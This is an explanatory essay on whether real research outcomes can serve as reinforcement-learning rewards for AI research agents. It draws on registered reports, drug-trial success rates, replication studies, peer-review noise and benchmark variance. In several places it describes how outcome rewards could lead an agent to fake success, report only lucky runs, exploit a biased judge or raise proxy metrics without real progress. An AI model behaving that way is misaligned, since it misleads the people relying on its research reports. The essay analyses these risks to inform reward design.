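# Are real research outcomes a usable reward for training AI research agents?

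## What does it mean to reward research with or without regard to its results?

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments or analyses, and reports what it found. Developers usually build one by connecting a large language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, to software that runs the model's code and returns the output. They then train the agent partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. This numerical score is called the reward.

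It is hard to say what a reward for research should measure. It could measure whether the agent's idea worked, or the quality of the work regardless of the results. Rewarding success gives the agent a motive to fake it, or to report only the runs that went well. Rewarding quality instead removes that motive, but critics say it would leave agents less capable, because nothing in the reward pushes them towards ideas that work. One reply is that real research success is so rare, so delayed and so affected by luck that an agent would learn little from it anyway.

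### How reinforcement learning trains a research agent

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text before it. Reinforcement learning adjusts them in a repeating cycle. The model attempts a task, choosing partly at random, so two attempts at the same task differ. A program or a judge (a person or another model that reads the work) then gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the choices in well-rewarded attempts more probable and those in badly rewarded attempts less probable. Researchers call these policy gradient methods. A widely used one, GRPO, compares each attempt's reward with the average reward for a group of attempts at the same task.

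An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the reward. For a school mathematics problem, an episode may be a page of reasoning, and checking the answer takes a moment. A research agent's episode is much longer. The agent reads the task and perhaps some papers, chooses a hypothesis, writes code, finds a bug, runs the code again, decides which comparisons to make and when to stop, and writes a report. It may make hundreds of decisions before receiving a single number as its reward, and working out which decisions were responsible for that number is the problem of credit assignment. The simplest methods don't try to solve it, and instead raise or lower the probability of every choice in the episode together.

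### One failed experiment under two rewards

Suppose an agent must make a small language model learn faster. It guesses that the model will do better if it trains on short documents first and long ones later. The agent trains five models the old way and five the new way, each from a different random starting point, and measures their error on text not used in training. The average error is 3.41 for the old method and 3.42 for the new one, and runs within each group differ by more than 0.01. The agent reports that the new method gave no gain.

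An outcome reward depends on whether the agent's idea worked or its result was positive. Here a developer might set it equal to the drop in error, which is about zero. If other attempts at the task scored higher, the update makes everything in this episode less probable, including the guess about document order, the repeat runs, the fair comparison and the plain statement that nothing happened. Suppose that in another attempt the agent tested the same useless idea with one run on each side, got a lucky 3.36 for the new method, and announced a breakthrough. That attempt would earn a high reward, and the update would make single runs and bold announcements more common, even though nobody asked for them.

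A results-blind reward depends on the question, design, execution and honesty of the research, and stays the same whatever the results are. The judge might use a rubric, a list of scoring criteria such as whether the idea was worth testing given what people knew beforehand, whether the old method got as much tuning as the new one, whether five runs were enough to detect a gain worth having, and whether the report matches the logs. A careful experiment that fails would score well above a lucky single run. The judge has to see the results to compare the report with the logs, but must not raise the score because the new method won.

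Ignoring results becomes a drawback when a third attempt succeeds. Suppose an equally careful episode tests a different idea that looked about as promising on paper, and the error falls by a tenth. Under a results-blind reward, this episode earns the same as the careful attempt that failed, so the update does nothing to favour whatever hunch produced the better idea, unless the judge could already tell from the proposal that it was better.

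### The precedent in scientific publishing

Human scientists are also rewarded for outcomes, since journals prefer positive findings and careers depend on publishing in journals. *Registered Reports*, a guide from the Center for Open Science, which promotes registered reports, lists the habits that result. Some researchers collect data until a test comes out statistically significant, or run many analyses and report the ones they like. Some look at the data first and then present a hypothesis as if they had held it all along, which is called HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"). Journals add publication bias by rejecting negative results.

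The computer scientist Norbert Fuhr complains that his field's top conferences and journals accept only papers that show better performance, and reject papers that offer insight without it. His complaint appears in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023), the record of a seminar on search engines and recommender systems. Doctoral students must publish to get their degree, so they may be tempted to cheat when their method doesn't improve performance. The agent with the document-order idea is in nearly the same situation, though a student's conscience or supervisor may prevent the cheating.

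Fuhr's remedy was to review papers without their results, as some psychology journals already did. According to OSKB's *How do registered reports work?*, Greve, Bröder and Erdfelder suggested "result-blind peer review" in 2013. A closely related format is the registered report, which Chambers and colleagues explained and defended against common objections in a 2014 article. Researchers first submit an introduction, a full description of their methods and planned analyses, and any pilot results. If reviewers approve, the journal gives an "in-principle acceptance", a commitment to publish if the researchers follow their plan. The researchers then collect the data and submit the paper for a second review with the results and discussion added, reporting any unplanned analyses under a separate heading. The journal can still refuse the paper for departing from the protocol, failing quality checks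 or being unclearly written, but not because the hypothesis failed. The Center for Open Science counts over 300 journals that have used the format, some of them only for a single special issue.

Chris Chambers, a psychologist who chairs the committee overseeing the format, says it changes the incentive "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one". Publishing a plan in advance is not enough to achieve this. Cambridge University Press notes in its *FAQs for Registered Reports* that a registered plan makes research more transparent but leaves reviewers free to judge the finished paper by its results. Under results-blind review, they judge the study earlier, before they see its results. They still assess how novel and important it is, so equally careful studies can be rated differently. A results-blind reward for an agent can likewise be higher for a promising question than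 for a dull one.

One objection to registered reports is that they could become a dumping ground for negative findings of little interest. The Center for Open Science addresses this by requiring studies that rely on significance tests to have at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect being tested, if it exists, so that a negative result is informative. Submissions generally also need checks that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as a control condition that should produce a known effect, to distinguish a failed idea from a botched experiment. An agent's rubric could likewise require the agent to show, before testing document order, that its setup can detect an improvement already known to be real.

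The analogy with registered reports has limits. The Center for Open Science offers the format for research that tests hypotheses and doesn't claim that it suits every science. More importantly, registered reports remove results only from the decision to publish. Scientists still notice when their ideas never work, and so do colleagues, funders and prize committees. An agent trained only on results-blind reward would not face that pressure, so the success of registered reports among humans doesn't show how such an agent would turn out.

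### From benchmark scores to cured patients

Research outcomes that could serve as rewards take very different amounts of time to arrive. The quickest is a gain on a benchmark, a standard test with a numerical score, which may take minutes or days. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, frmsaul (2026) calls problems whose numerical results anyone can easily verify "number-go-up tasks". They suit AI agents well because they are easy to verify, though frmsaul adds that human researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth raising.

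Acceptance by expert reviewers takes weeks or months. For registered reports, the first-stage decision alone takes about nine weeks on average, according to the Center for Open Science, excluding the time authors spend on revisions. Under ordinary review, acceptance depends partly on the results and partly on the reviewers' opinion of what those results will lead to. Replication, in which another team repeats the work and gets the same answer, is slower and often never happens. Uptake by other researchers, who use the method or build on the finding, can take years. Practical benefit, such as a drug that cures people, comes last.

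Uptake and practical benefit are final outcomes, the reasons people ultimately value research. A benchmark gain after a short training run is a proxy outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for a final one. Acceptance and replication fall somewhere between. The gap between a proxy and a final outcome can be large, and medicine has built institutions to deal with it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026), on how the US drug regulator should treat AI-designed medicines, argues that a model's prediction, however sophisticated, is no evidence that a drug will help patients. An agent rewarded for predicted binding between a drug and its target is therefore learning to design drugs that are predicted to bind well. Whether it is also learning to design good drugs depends on how well predicted binding tracks benefit to patients.

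### The argument in steps

The reply to the critics of results-blind reward runs as follows.

1. Results-blind reward is said to cost capability, because it pays the same for a good idea that works and an equally plausible one that does not.
2. That cost is a comparison. It assumes that the alternative, outcome reward, would teach agents well.
3. Final outcomes are rare, late and noisy, so they would make a weak training signal.
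4. The capability that developers give up by ignoring results is therefore smaller than it looks.

*AI Safety Isn’t So Unique*, another LessWrong essay, states the third step clearly. It mainly argues that AI safety research is not unusually hard to automate, since every field struggles to tell which work is valuable. It also considers training agents on the outcomes of whole research projects, and finds that for almost all research the time from idea to real-world effect is much too long. A developer cannot wait for a drug to pass through clinical trials before updating the model. Machine learning is faster, but even there a developer cannot wait for the next frontier training run, the very expensive training of a company's most advanced model, to learn whether a technique helped. Better AI does not obviously shorten the wait. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*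 notes that patients' bodies need time to metabolise a drug and develop side effects, however capable the AI that designed it.

The essay argues mostly that results come late. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is a better source on their noise. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Patel disputes the view that AI should be especially good at science because science is verifiable and AI has advanced fastest where answers are easy to verify, as in coding and mathematics. He points out that Copernicus's sun-centred model of 1543 predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's older one, so a reward for accuracy would have gone to the wrong theory. The yearly shift in the stars' apparent positions, which a moving earth implies, was first measured in 1838.

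Patel's other pair of cases is closer to an agent's situation. Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was the cause, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly where he had predicted in 1846. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's path in 1915. The reasoning was much the same both times, but a policy gradient would have strengthened it after the first case and weakened it after the second. These are some of the largest discoveries in the history of science, whereas most research has smaller aims and can be checked sooner. Patel's examples therefore support step 3 much better for conceptual breakthroughs than for a new way of ordering training documents.

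There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4, because step 3 is about final outcomes, and a developer who cannot wait for those will use proxies. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* expects this and warns that agents then usually learn to raise the proxy without improving what it stands for. It remarks that in machine learning, whether the line on the graph went up matters less than "which line went up." If proxies nonetheless teach agents a good deal about finding ideas that work, then results-blind reward does give up useful training signal, however slow the clinical trials are.

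The essay does not defend results-blind reward either. Its author expects that a model trained to please a judge of research quality would produce work that looks good to the judge but is of little use. The author tentatively hopes instead to train habits, such as checking one's work, making predictions and considering other approaches, in settings where people can judge them, and to rely on the habits carrying over to harder research. Human researchers learn in a somewhat similar way, without waiting for the verdict on hundreds of papers, though the author concedes that the method is unreliable.

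"Weak" in step 3 is a matter of degree. A reward that favours good ideas only slightly more often than bad ones can still add up to a useful signal over enough episodes, so the size of the discount in step 4 depends partly on how many episodes a developer can run.

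## How rare is success in research, and how long does the verdict take?

Research success rates range from under 7% to 96%, largely because people count different things as success. A drug succeeds when a regulator approves it, a website change when it raises sales or clicks, and a psychology hypothesis when the data support it. The time to a verdict varies even more, from a few days to a few centuries.

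### Drugs

Medicine has unusually good records of success and failure. A new drug goes through three phases of trials in people. Phase I mainly checks its safety, Phase II looks for signs that it works, and Phase III tests it on more patients. The company then applies for approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives the success rate at each stage between 2014 and 2023, using a commercial database from Citeline. The rate was 47.3% in Phase I, 28.0% in Phase II, 55.0% in Phase III and 91.8% for applications. Multiplying the four gives an overall success rate of 6.7%, or about one drug in 15. The equivalent figure in 2014 was 10.4%.

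Other researchers get higher numbers by counting differently. Citeline counts each pairing of a drug with a disease separately. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each active ingredient once, as a success if it ever won a first approval. A drug that works against one disease and fails against three others is therefore one success in this count, but one success and three failures in Citeline's. The average success rate across 18 large companies was 14.3%, ranging from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. The paper also cites earlier estimates from below 7% to above 25%. Estimates also depend on the data used. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) warns that earlier estimates relied on fairly small samples from industry databases, which may not be representative.

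Success has not become more common despite sixty years of progress in biology. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, gathered failure rates from 25 publications and found an average of about 90% in the 1960s, 80% in the 1980s and 91% in the 2010s. Several of these researchers work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that animal tests predict poorly. But their figure for the 2010s is close to Citeline's.

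About 77% of the failures examined had biological causes, such as a drug being unsafe or ineffective. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed causes, so an agent that designed a sound drug could receive no reward because the company changed its plans. Approval rates also vary by disease. In Citeline's data, 19.1% of drugs for blood diseases reach approval, compared with 4.5% for respiratory diseases. An agent could roughly quadruple its average reward by switching from respiratory to blood diseases, without getting any better at designing drugs.

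All these rates describe ideas that have already passed a filter, since a drug normally has to look safe and effective in animals before anyone gives it to people. An agent that proposes molecules or disease mechanisms starts much earlier, where the base rate (the share of tried ideas that are good) must be lower.

AI may raise these rates. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at emerging companies succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. But the sample was small, and the two groups did about equally well in Phase II. Too few of the drugs have finished Phase III to tell whether AI has raised the share that reach patients.

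### Website changes

Technology companies test ideas much faster. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to see either the existing version of a page or a new one, then compares results such as purchases per visitor. *Introduction and Motivation*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix among the heavy users of such tests.

Even in A/B tests, most ideas fail to improve the metric they target. Slides by Kohavi (2022) list success rates of 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. Some of these successes will be false positives, meaning positive results from changes that do nothing. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) sets out to correct related misreadings of A/B tests.

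The lower rates probably come from products that engineers have been improving for years, which have few easy gains left. Chancellor mentions that the same may be true of drugs, because earlier researchers took the simpler targets. If so, a success rate depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the skill of the person or agent working on it, and a skilled agent working on a mature product may succeed less often than a less skilled one working on a new product.

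Collections of past tests can make success look more common. In *Squoosh Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on 318 website tests, the new version won 137 times (43%), the old version won 113 times, and 68 tests were inconclusive. The 43% is not a base rate, because the tests that qualified for the benchmark may differ from everything the companies tried.

### Hypotheses in psychology

Academic papers are an even worse guide, because journals publish so few failures. Registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known, make it possible to estimate how many failures are missing. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers picked at random from the same field. Among the ordinary papers, 96% reported that the data supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports.

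If hypotheses in ordinary research also hold up 44% of the time, and journals publish every positive result, then 96 published successes should come with about 122 failures, but only 4 are published. Researchers either left the others unpublished or turned them into successes through the practices that registered reports are meant to prevent.

The true gap may be smaller, because the two groups of papers differ in other ways. Researchers may choose the registered format for hypotheses they already doubt, and 41 of the 71 registered reports repeated earlier studies, often ones that others had questioned. Of the 30 that tested something new, half found support for their hypothesis. That is still far below 96%, so a developer who used the journal success rate as the base rate for an agent's ideas would expect far too many of them to succeed.

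Success at a rate of 44% or 50% is not rare. Supporting one hypothesis is a small step, whereas a drug has to pass several stages in a row, and even fairly good odds at each stage multiply to poor odds overall. The claim that success is rare therefore fits final outcomes much better than single experiments.

### How long recognition takes

Clinical development, from the first trial in people to approval, took a median of 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). Roland attributes the recent slowdown to longer gaps between trials and to longer trials, partly because recruiting patients takes time. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite an average of 14 years from the original idea to the drug's launch. A drug that fails Phase I does so years before it could have been approved, but passing Phase I gives little evidence of whether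 a drug will cure anyone.

In basic science, the delay before a Nobel Prize gives a rough idea of how long full recognition can take. *Growing Time Lag Threatens Nobels* (Fortunato, 2014) measured the time between discovery and award. Before 1940, 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery. Since 1985, the shares have been 60% for physics, 52% for chemistry and 45% for medicine.

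However, a Nobel Prize can come years after scientists recognise a discovery's importance, partly because committees have a queue of deserving candidates. Biologists saw within months that the gene-editing method Doudna and Charpentier published in 2012 was important, but the prize came in 2020. The verdict on Peter Higgs's 1964 prediction was itself slow, because physicists did not find the particle until 2012. The Nobel lag is therefore an upper limit on how long scientists take to recognise a discovery, and the actual time is often much shorter.

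Citations provide a measure that covers ordinary papers too. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, searched 22 million papers for ones that other researchers ignored for years and then suddenly began to cite. Their measure, the beauty coefficient, starts with a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year *t* up to the peak year *T*, they take the gap between the line, *L*(*t*), and the actual citations, *c*(*t*), and add up the gaps:

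B = Σ [*L*(*t*) − *c*(*t*)] / max(1, *c*(*t*)), for *t* = 0 to *T*

A paper whose citations rise steadily from 0 to 10 a year over ten years scores 0, because its citations follow the line exactly. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 10 in the next year scores 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45.

One of the high scorers is a 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on a strange consequence of quantum mechanics, which drew much more attention in the 1990s as the field of quantum information grew. Another is a 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide, which became popular about half a century later, when materials scientists wanted it for making graphene. No reviewer in 1958 could have scored it for that use. Ke and colleagues found no clear line between such sleeping beauties and other papers, since delayed recognition is a matter of degree. Many of the extreme cases became important in a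 different discipline from the one where they appeared.

Citations are a flawed measure, since researchers also cite papers because they are fashionable or wrong. The study still shows that an early citation count would be a poor final reward for some research that later proved very useful.

### Why some machine learning has to wait for a large model

Machine learning can face these delays too, even though a training run on a small model may take only hours, because a method that helps a small model can do nothing for a large one, or even harm it.

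Suppose the error of an ordinary training method starts at 4.00 and falls by 10% with each tenfold increase in computing power. The error of a new method starts at 3.90 but falls by only 8% with each increase.

| Computing power | Error, ordinary method | Error, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.59 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.30 |

An agent that tested only the smallest size would report a clear improvement and be rewarded for it, but the new method would be the wrong choice for a large model. This could happen, for example, if the method helps a model learn more from limited data and the large model has plenty. Testing several sizes would help here, because the shrinking gap is a warning and developers routinely extrapolate from small runs to large ones. But extrapolation can fail when a problem such as unstable training first appears at large scale.

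Some methods can't be tested on small models. A technique for improving reasoning on hard mathematics will show no gain in a model too weak to solve any of the problems even with it. Testing it requires a more capable model, and for the most ambitious techniques this may mean a company's next frontier training run. Companies do few such runs, and each combines many changes, so even after a clear success it would be uncertain which change was responsible.

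Through much of the 1990s and 2000s, neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, often did worse than other methods on the datasets researchers had. Then in 2012 a neural network trained on far more images, with faster chips, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A reward for the best score on a 2002 benchmark would often have steered an agent away from neural networks.

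### When the better theory fits the data worse

Early evidence can also favour the wrong theory, as it did when it favoured Ptolemy's theory over Copernicus's. Patel's essay *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* uses this example and traces heliocentrism, the theory that the earth goes round the sun, from antiquity onwards. The essay grew out of Patel's 2026 interview with the physicist Michael Nielsen on the Dwarkesh podcast, which covers the same history.

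Aristarchus proposed in the third century BC that the earth moves around the sun. His critics replied that if the earth moved, the stars should appear to shift over the year, as nearby trees shift against distant hills as a traveller walks past. They saw no shift. The correct explanation was that the stars are too far away for the naked eye to detect it, but that would have sounded like an excuse.

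When Copernicus revived the sun-centred theory in 1543, the competing model was the earth-centred one that Ptolemy had built in the second century AD. In Ptolemy's model, each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger circle. The epicycle's centre changes speed so that its motion looks steady from an off-centre point called the equant. This approximates fairly well how a planet speeds up and slows down along its elliptical orbit. Copernicus believed that heavenly bodies must move steadily in circles, so he dropped the equant and had to add more small circles to compensate. According to Patel, his model was therefore less accurate than Ptolemy's and no simpler.

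Suppose a developer in 1543 rewards an astronomy agent for matching the recorded positions of the planets. In a group of attempts, most adjust Ptolemy's circles and one puts the sun in the middle. The sun-centred attempt scores below the group's average, so GRPO makes the agent less likely to propose that idea again. Deducting points for every extra circle wouldn't help, because Copernicus used more of them.

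The one good reason to prefer Copernicus at the time was that his theory explained why planets such as Mars occasionally appear to stop and move backwards for a few weeks. Ptolemy needed epicycles to produce this effect, but in a sun-centred system it follows automatically, because the earth overtakes Mars on a faster inner orbit. The theory also implied that Venus should show a full set of phases like the moon's, which Galileo saw in 1610.

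Both points fitted a third theory equally well, Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets orbit the sun while the sun orbits the earth. Galileo's observation was strong evidence against Ptolemy, but it didn't distinguish between Copernicus and Brahe. Patel says a strict believer in testing theories by experiment would have had to wait for that until 1838, when Bessel measured the shift of a star. That date is rather late, since James Bradley had already found a different yearly motion of the stars in the 1720s that only a moving earth could easily explain. Even Bradley's evidence came almost two centuries after Copernicus published.

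Astronomers had mostly made up their minds before then. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses and published the last of his three laws of planetary motion in 1619. Newton's *Principia* of 1687 explained those laws by gravity. Nielsen finds the case compelling because the same theory covers the planets, falling objects on earth and the tides, which had seemed unrelated. So the value of Copernicus's idea lay mostly in what Kepler and Newton later did with it, which a reward at the end of Copernicus's own episode could not have included.

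Patel suspects that modern training would run into the same difficulty. He says in the interview that a model trained on planetary observations in 1500 would keep adding epicycles, because moving the sun to the centre brings no immediate gain in accuracy. Nielsen is less pessimistic. He suggests that researchers could start with a complicated model and repeatedly push it towards a simpler explanation. He also points out that Einstein had a reason to replace Newton's gravity before any new measurement required it. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, whereas special relativity, published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Anyone who understood both theories could see that they conflicted, so researchers can recognise some progress in theory without waiting for an experiment.

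Another case from the interview shows that a clear experimental result may settle little. In 1887 Michelson and Morley looked for signs that the earth was moving through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light waves, and found none. The result ruled out only some of the ether theories Michelson was comparing, and he believed in the ether for the rest of his life, though textbooks often present the experiment as the end of it. Lorentz, who also believed in the ether, worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity but interpreted it differently from Einstein, so a reward for the correct equations would have gone to both.

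Better measurements can make a good idea look worse. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all elements are whole numbers. Most came close, but chlorine came out at 35.5. More precise measurements gave 35.46, which wasn't a simple fraction either. Almost a century passed before scientists realised that natural chlorine is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights, and that the weight of each isotope is close to a whole number.

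Patel concludes that reinforcement learning can't easily train an agent to make big conceptual breakthroughs, and that a community of AI scientists would need some members stubborn enough to pursue an unpopular idea for decades. (He has since become more optimistic about AI research.) A reward based on quick results would discourage that stubbornness. But stubbornness also kept Michelson looking for the ether, and nobody can tell in advance whether the idea an agent refuses to give up is right.

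### Most research is not a revolution

Patel's cases are famous partly because they were so strange. Nielsen makes a related point about anomalies, observations that don't fit the accepted theory. People remember the few that overthrew a theory and forget the rest. In the 1990s, for example, physicists noticed that the Pioneer spacecraft were slightly off course, and some hoped for a new theory of gravity. The accepted explanation today is that the craft give off slightly more heat in one direction. Nielsen guessed in conversation that 99.9% of anomalies end this way.

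A scientist who suspects the equipment first will therefore nearly always be right, and an agent could learn that habit from ordinary results. Agents could also learn most of their current research work this way. They can measure whether a program runs faster, and a website test usually finishes within weeks. Testing whether short documents should come first in training takes a few days for a small model.

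Fast verdicts can also depend on slow work by others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success of AI in science. Nielsen explains that it relied on about 180,000 protein structures that experimenters had worked out over decades, at a cost of several billion dollars. A computer could then compare a predicted shape with a measured one almost instantly. Fields without such measurements have to produce them before an agent can learn from them.

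The table gives rough figures for each kind of outcome. Delays listed without a source are estimates of the usual order of magnitude.

| Outcome | What counts as success | Typical success rate | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small machine-learning experiment | A benchmark score improves | Varies too much with the task for a general figure | Minutes to days |
| Website change | The target number improves in an A/B test | 8% to 33% at large companies (Kohavi) | Days to weeks |
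| Psychology hypothesis | The data support it | 44% in registered reports, 96% in ordinary papers (Scheel and colleagues) | Months to years |
| Training method for frontier models | It helps in a full-scale run | No public figure | Months to years |
| New drug | A regulator approves it after trials in people | 7% (Chancellor) to 14% (Schuhmacher and colleagues) | About 10 years (IQVIA) |
| Major scientific discovery | It wins a Nobel Prize | A tiny fraction of all research | Often over 20 years (Fortunato) |
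| New conceptual framework | It replaces the old one and leads to further discoveries | Too few cases to estimate | Decades to centuries (*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*) |

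## How much does a result say about the quality of the research?

Even a result that arrives quickly can mislead a developer about the quality of the research. Good research can fail because the idea was false or because the experiment missed a real effect, and poor research can succeed through luck or selective reporting. An outcome reward then favors the poor research over the good, as in the document-order example.

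Critics of results-blind reward may not mind that failures go unrewarded, since they want agents that find ideas that work. But rewarding a false idea that merely looked good doesn't serve that purpose. How often this happens depends mostly on how many of the agent's ideas are good and how easily a bad one can pass the test.

### A thousand ideas

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10% are good. A good idea gives a positive result 80% of the time, and a bad one does 5% of the time. Scientists commonly aim for these rates when they plan a study.

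| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good ideas | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Bad ideas | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All ideas | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 positive results, 80 (64%) come from good ideas. More than a third of the rewards go to bad ideas, even though the agent has done nothing wrong. Negative results are more reliable, since 98% of them come from bad ideas, but 20 good ideas still get no reward.

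In general, if *b* is the base rate and good and bad ideas succeed with probabilities *p* and *q*, then

share of positive results that come from good ideas = *bp* / [*bp* + (1 − *b*)*q*]

With the same test, 94% of apparent successes would come from good ideas if half of all ideas were good, but only 14% would if one in a hundred were. So an apparent success is less trustworthy in fields where good ideas are rare.

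The table doesn't show how careful the agent was. The agent could have tested all 1,000 ideas equally well, in which case 875 tests received no reward despite being as good as the rest.

### How many published findings hold up

Nobody knows the true base rate in a real field, but researchers can repeat published studies and count how many give the same result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (*Nature*, April 2026) reports one of the largest such efforts, part of the SCORE programme. Teams retested 274 positive findings from 164 papers in fields such as economics, psychology and education. Most used samples so large that they were unlikely to miss a real effect, with a median chance of 99.6% of detecting one of the original size.

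When each paper is counted once, 49.3% of the replications found a statistically significant effect matching the original. Another 40.4% found no significant effect, and 9.7% found a significant effect with an opposing pattern. The median correlation also fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

These results don't show that half the original researchers did poor work. The teams chose only positive findings to replicate, and some of those will have been lucky, so the effects were bound to shrink somewhat. A replication can also miss a real effect, or differ from the original in a way that seemed unimportant but changed the result.

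Even the success rate depends on how success is measured. The project used thirteen measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested these measures on simulated studies of typical size and found that they could not reliably determine whether a replication succeeded from one original study and one replication. A developer who rewarded an agent for replicable findings could more than double the agent's success rate just by changing the measure.

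Some of the noise comes from choices researchers make after collecting the data. Universitat Oberta de Catalunya's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions* describes another part of SCORE, in which 457 analysts reanalysed the data from 100 published studies, with about five analysts per study. About 74% of the reanalyses supported the original conclusion, but all the analysts agreed with it for only 34% of the studies. Analysts of the same study had the same data and question, but differed over choices such as how to clean the data and which statistical model to use. A research agent has the same choices, and can try many options in an afternoon.

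### Two committees for the same paper

A developer could instead reward an agent when expert reviewers accept its paper. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how much acceptance depends on luck, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

The organisers of the 2014 experiment, Cortes and Lawrence, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment on 882 papers from 2021 and found disagreement on 23% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%.

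The 23% disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed over which papers to accept, because most of their agreement was about papers to reject. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%. Some of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and counting those as agreements lowers the overall rate to 16%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with three papers on both lists. A reward reserved for outstanding research would therefore be noisier than a reward for acceptance.

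More recent reviews seem about as noisy. *The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates the noise in reviews at another conference, ICLR, from 2017 to 2025. It simulates two committees of three reviewers each, and their disagreement for 2021 matches what NeurIPS measured that year.

To find the source of the noise, Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score for a paper into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own opinion of this paper

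After differences in reviewers' leniency were removed, the part of the score that reviewers shared and the part specific to each reviewer varied almost equally (variances of 1.28 and 1.27). About half the remaining variation in scores therefore depended on which reviewers read the paper.

Language models may be more consistent judges than people. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language-model reviewers agreed with each other more than the human committees at NeurIPS did. But Cortes and Lawrence point out that agreement doesn't make a decision correct. Two committees that accepted papers by counting the references would agree perfectly. They add that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, varied mistakes can be better than consistent ones, which would reject the same kind of paper every time. Consistent mistakes are also worse in training, because an agent can learn to exploit a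 judge that always overrates long reference lists.

Among papers rejected in 2014, those the human reviewers scored higher went on to collect more citations, but among accepted papers the scores had no relation to citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones. An agent rewarded for acceptance could probably learn to avoid obvious faults, but the reward would help it less in telling a decent idea from an excellent one.

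### Luck in benchmark scores

A benchmark score involves no reviewer, so it looks more objective. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scores vary when nothing important has changed. The researchers gave nine small language models the same mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices as it writes. The standard deviation of a model's score across seeds ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, taken from an American school competition, so solving one more adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on a different computer cluster moved the score by up to 8%.

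One of the models averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Suppose an agent makes a useless change to this model and tests each version once. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or about 6.8 points. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, the useless change will appear to gain at least 5 points about 23% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each version lowers that chance to about 1%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for tests this small.

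They then retested models that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10–15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement over the model they started from. Another model, DeepScaleR, did improve, from 28.7% to 37.0%. Two more improved on AIME'24, but their gains mostly didn't carry over to the next year's competition. Repeating the AIME'24 test can't reveal this problem, because every run uses the same 30 questions.

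These were small models on a test that has long been too easy for the strongest models, but the arithmetic applies to any short test. The arithmetic also shows that benchmark noise is easier to reduce than disagreement among reviewers. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation of the same model's score was only 0.3 points.

### Noise that an agent can influence

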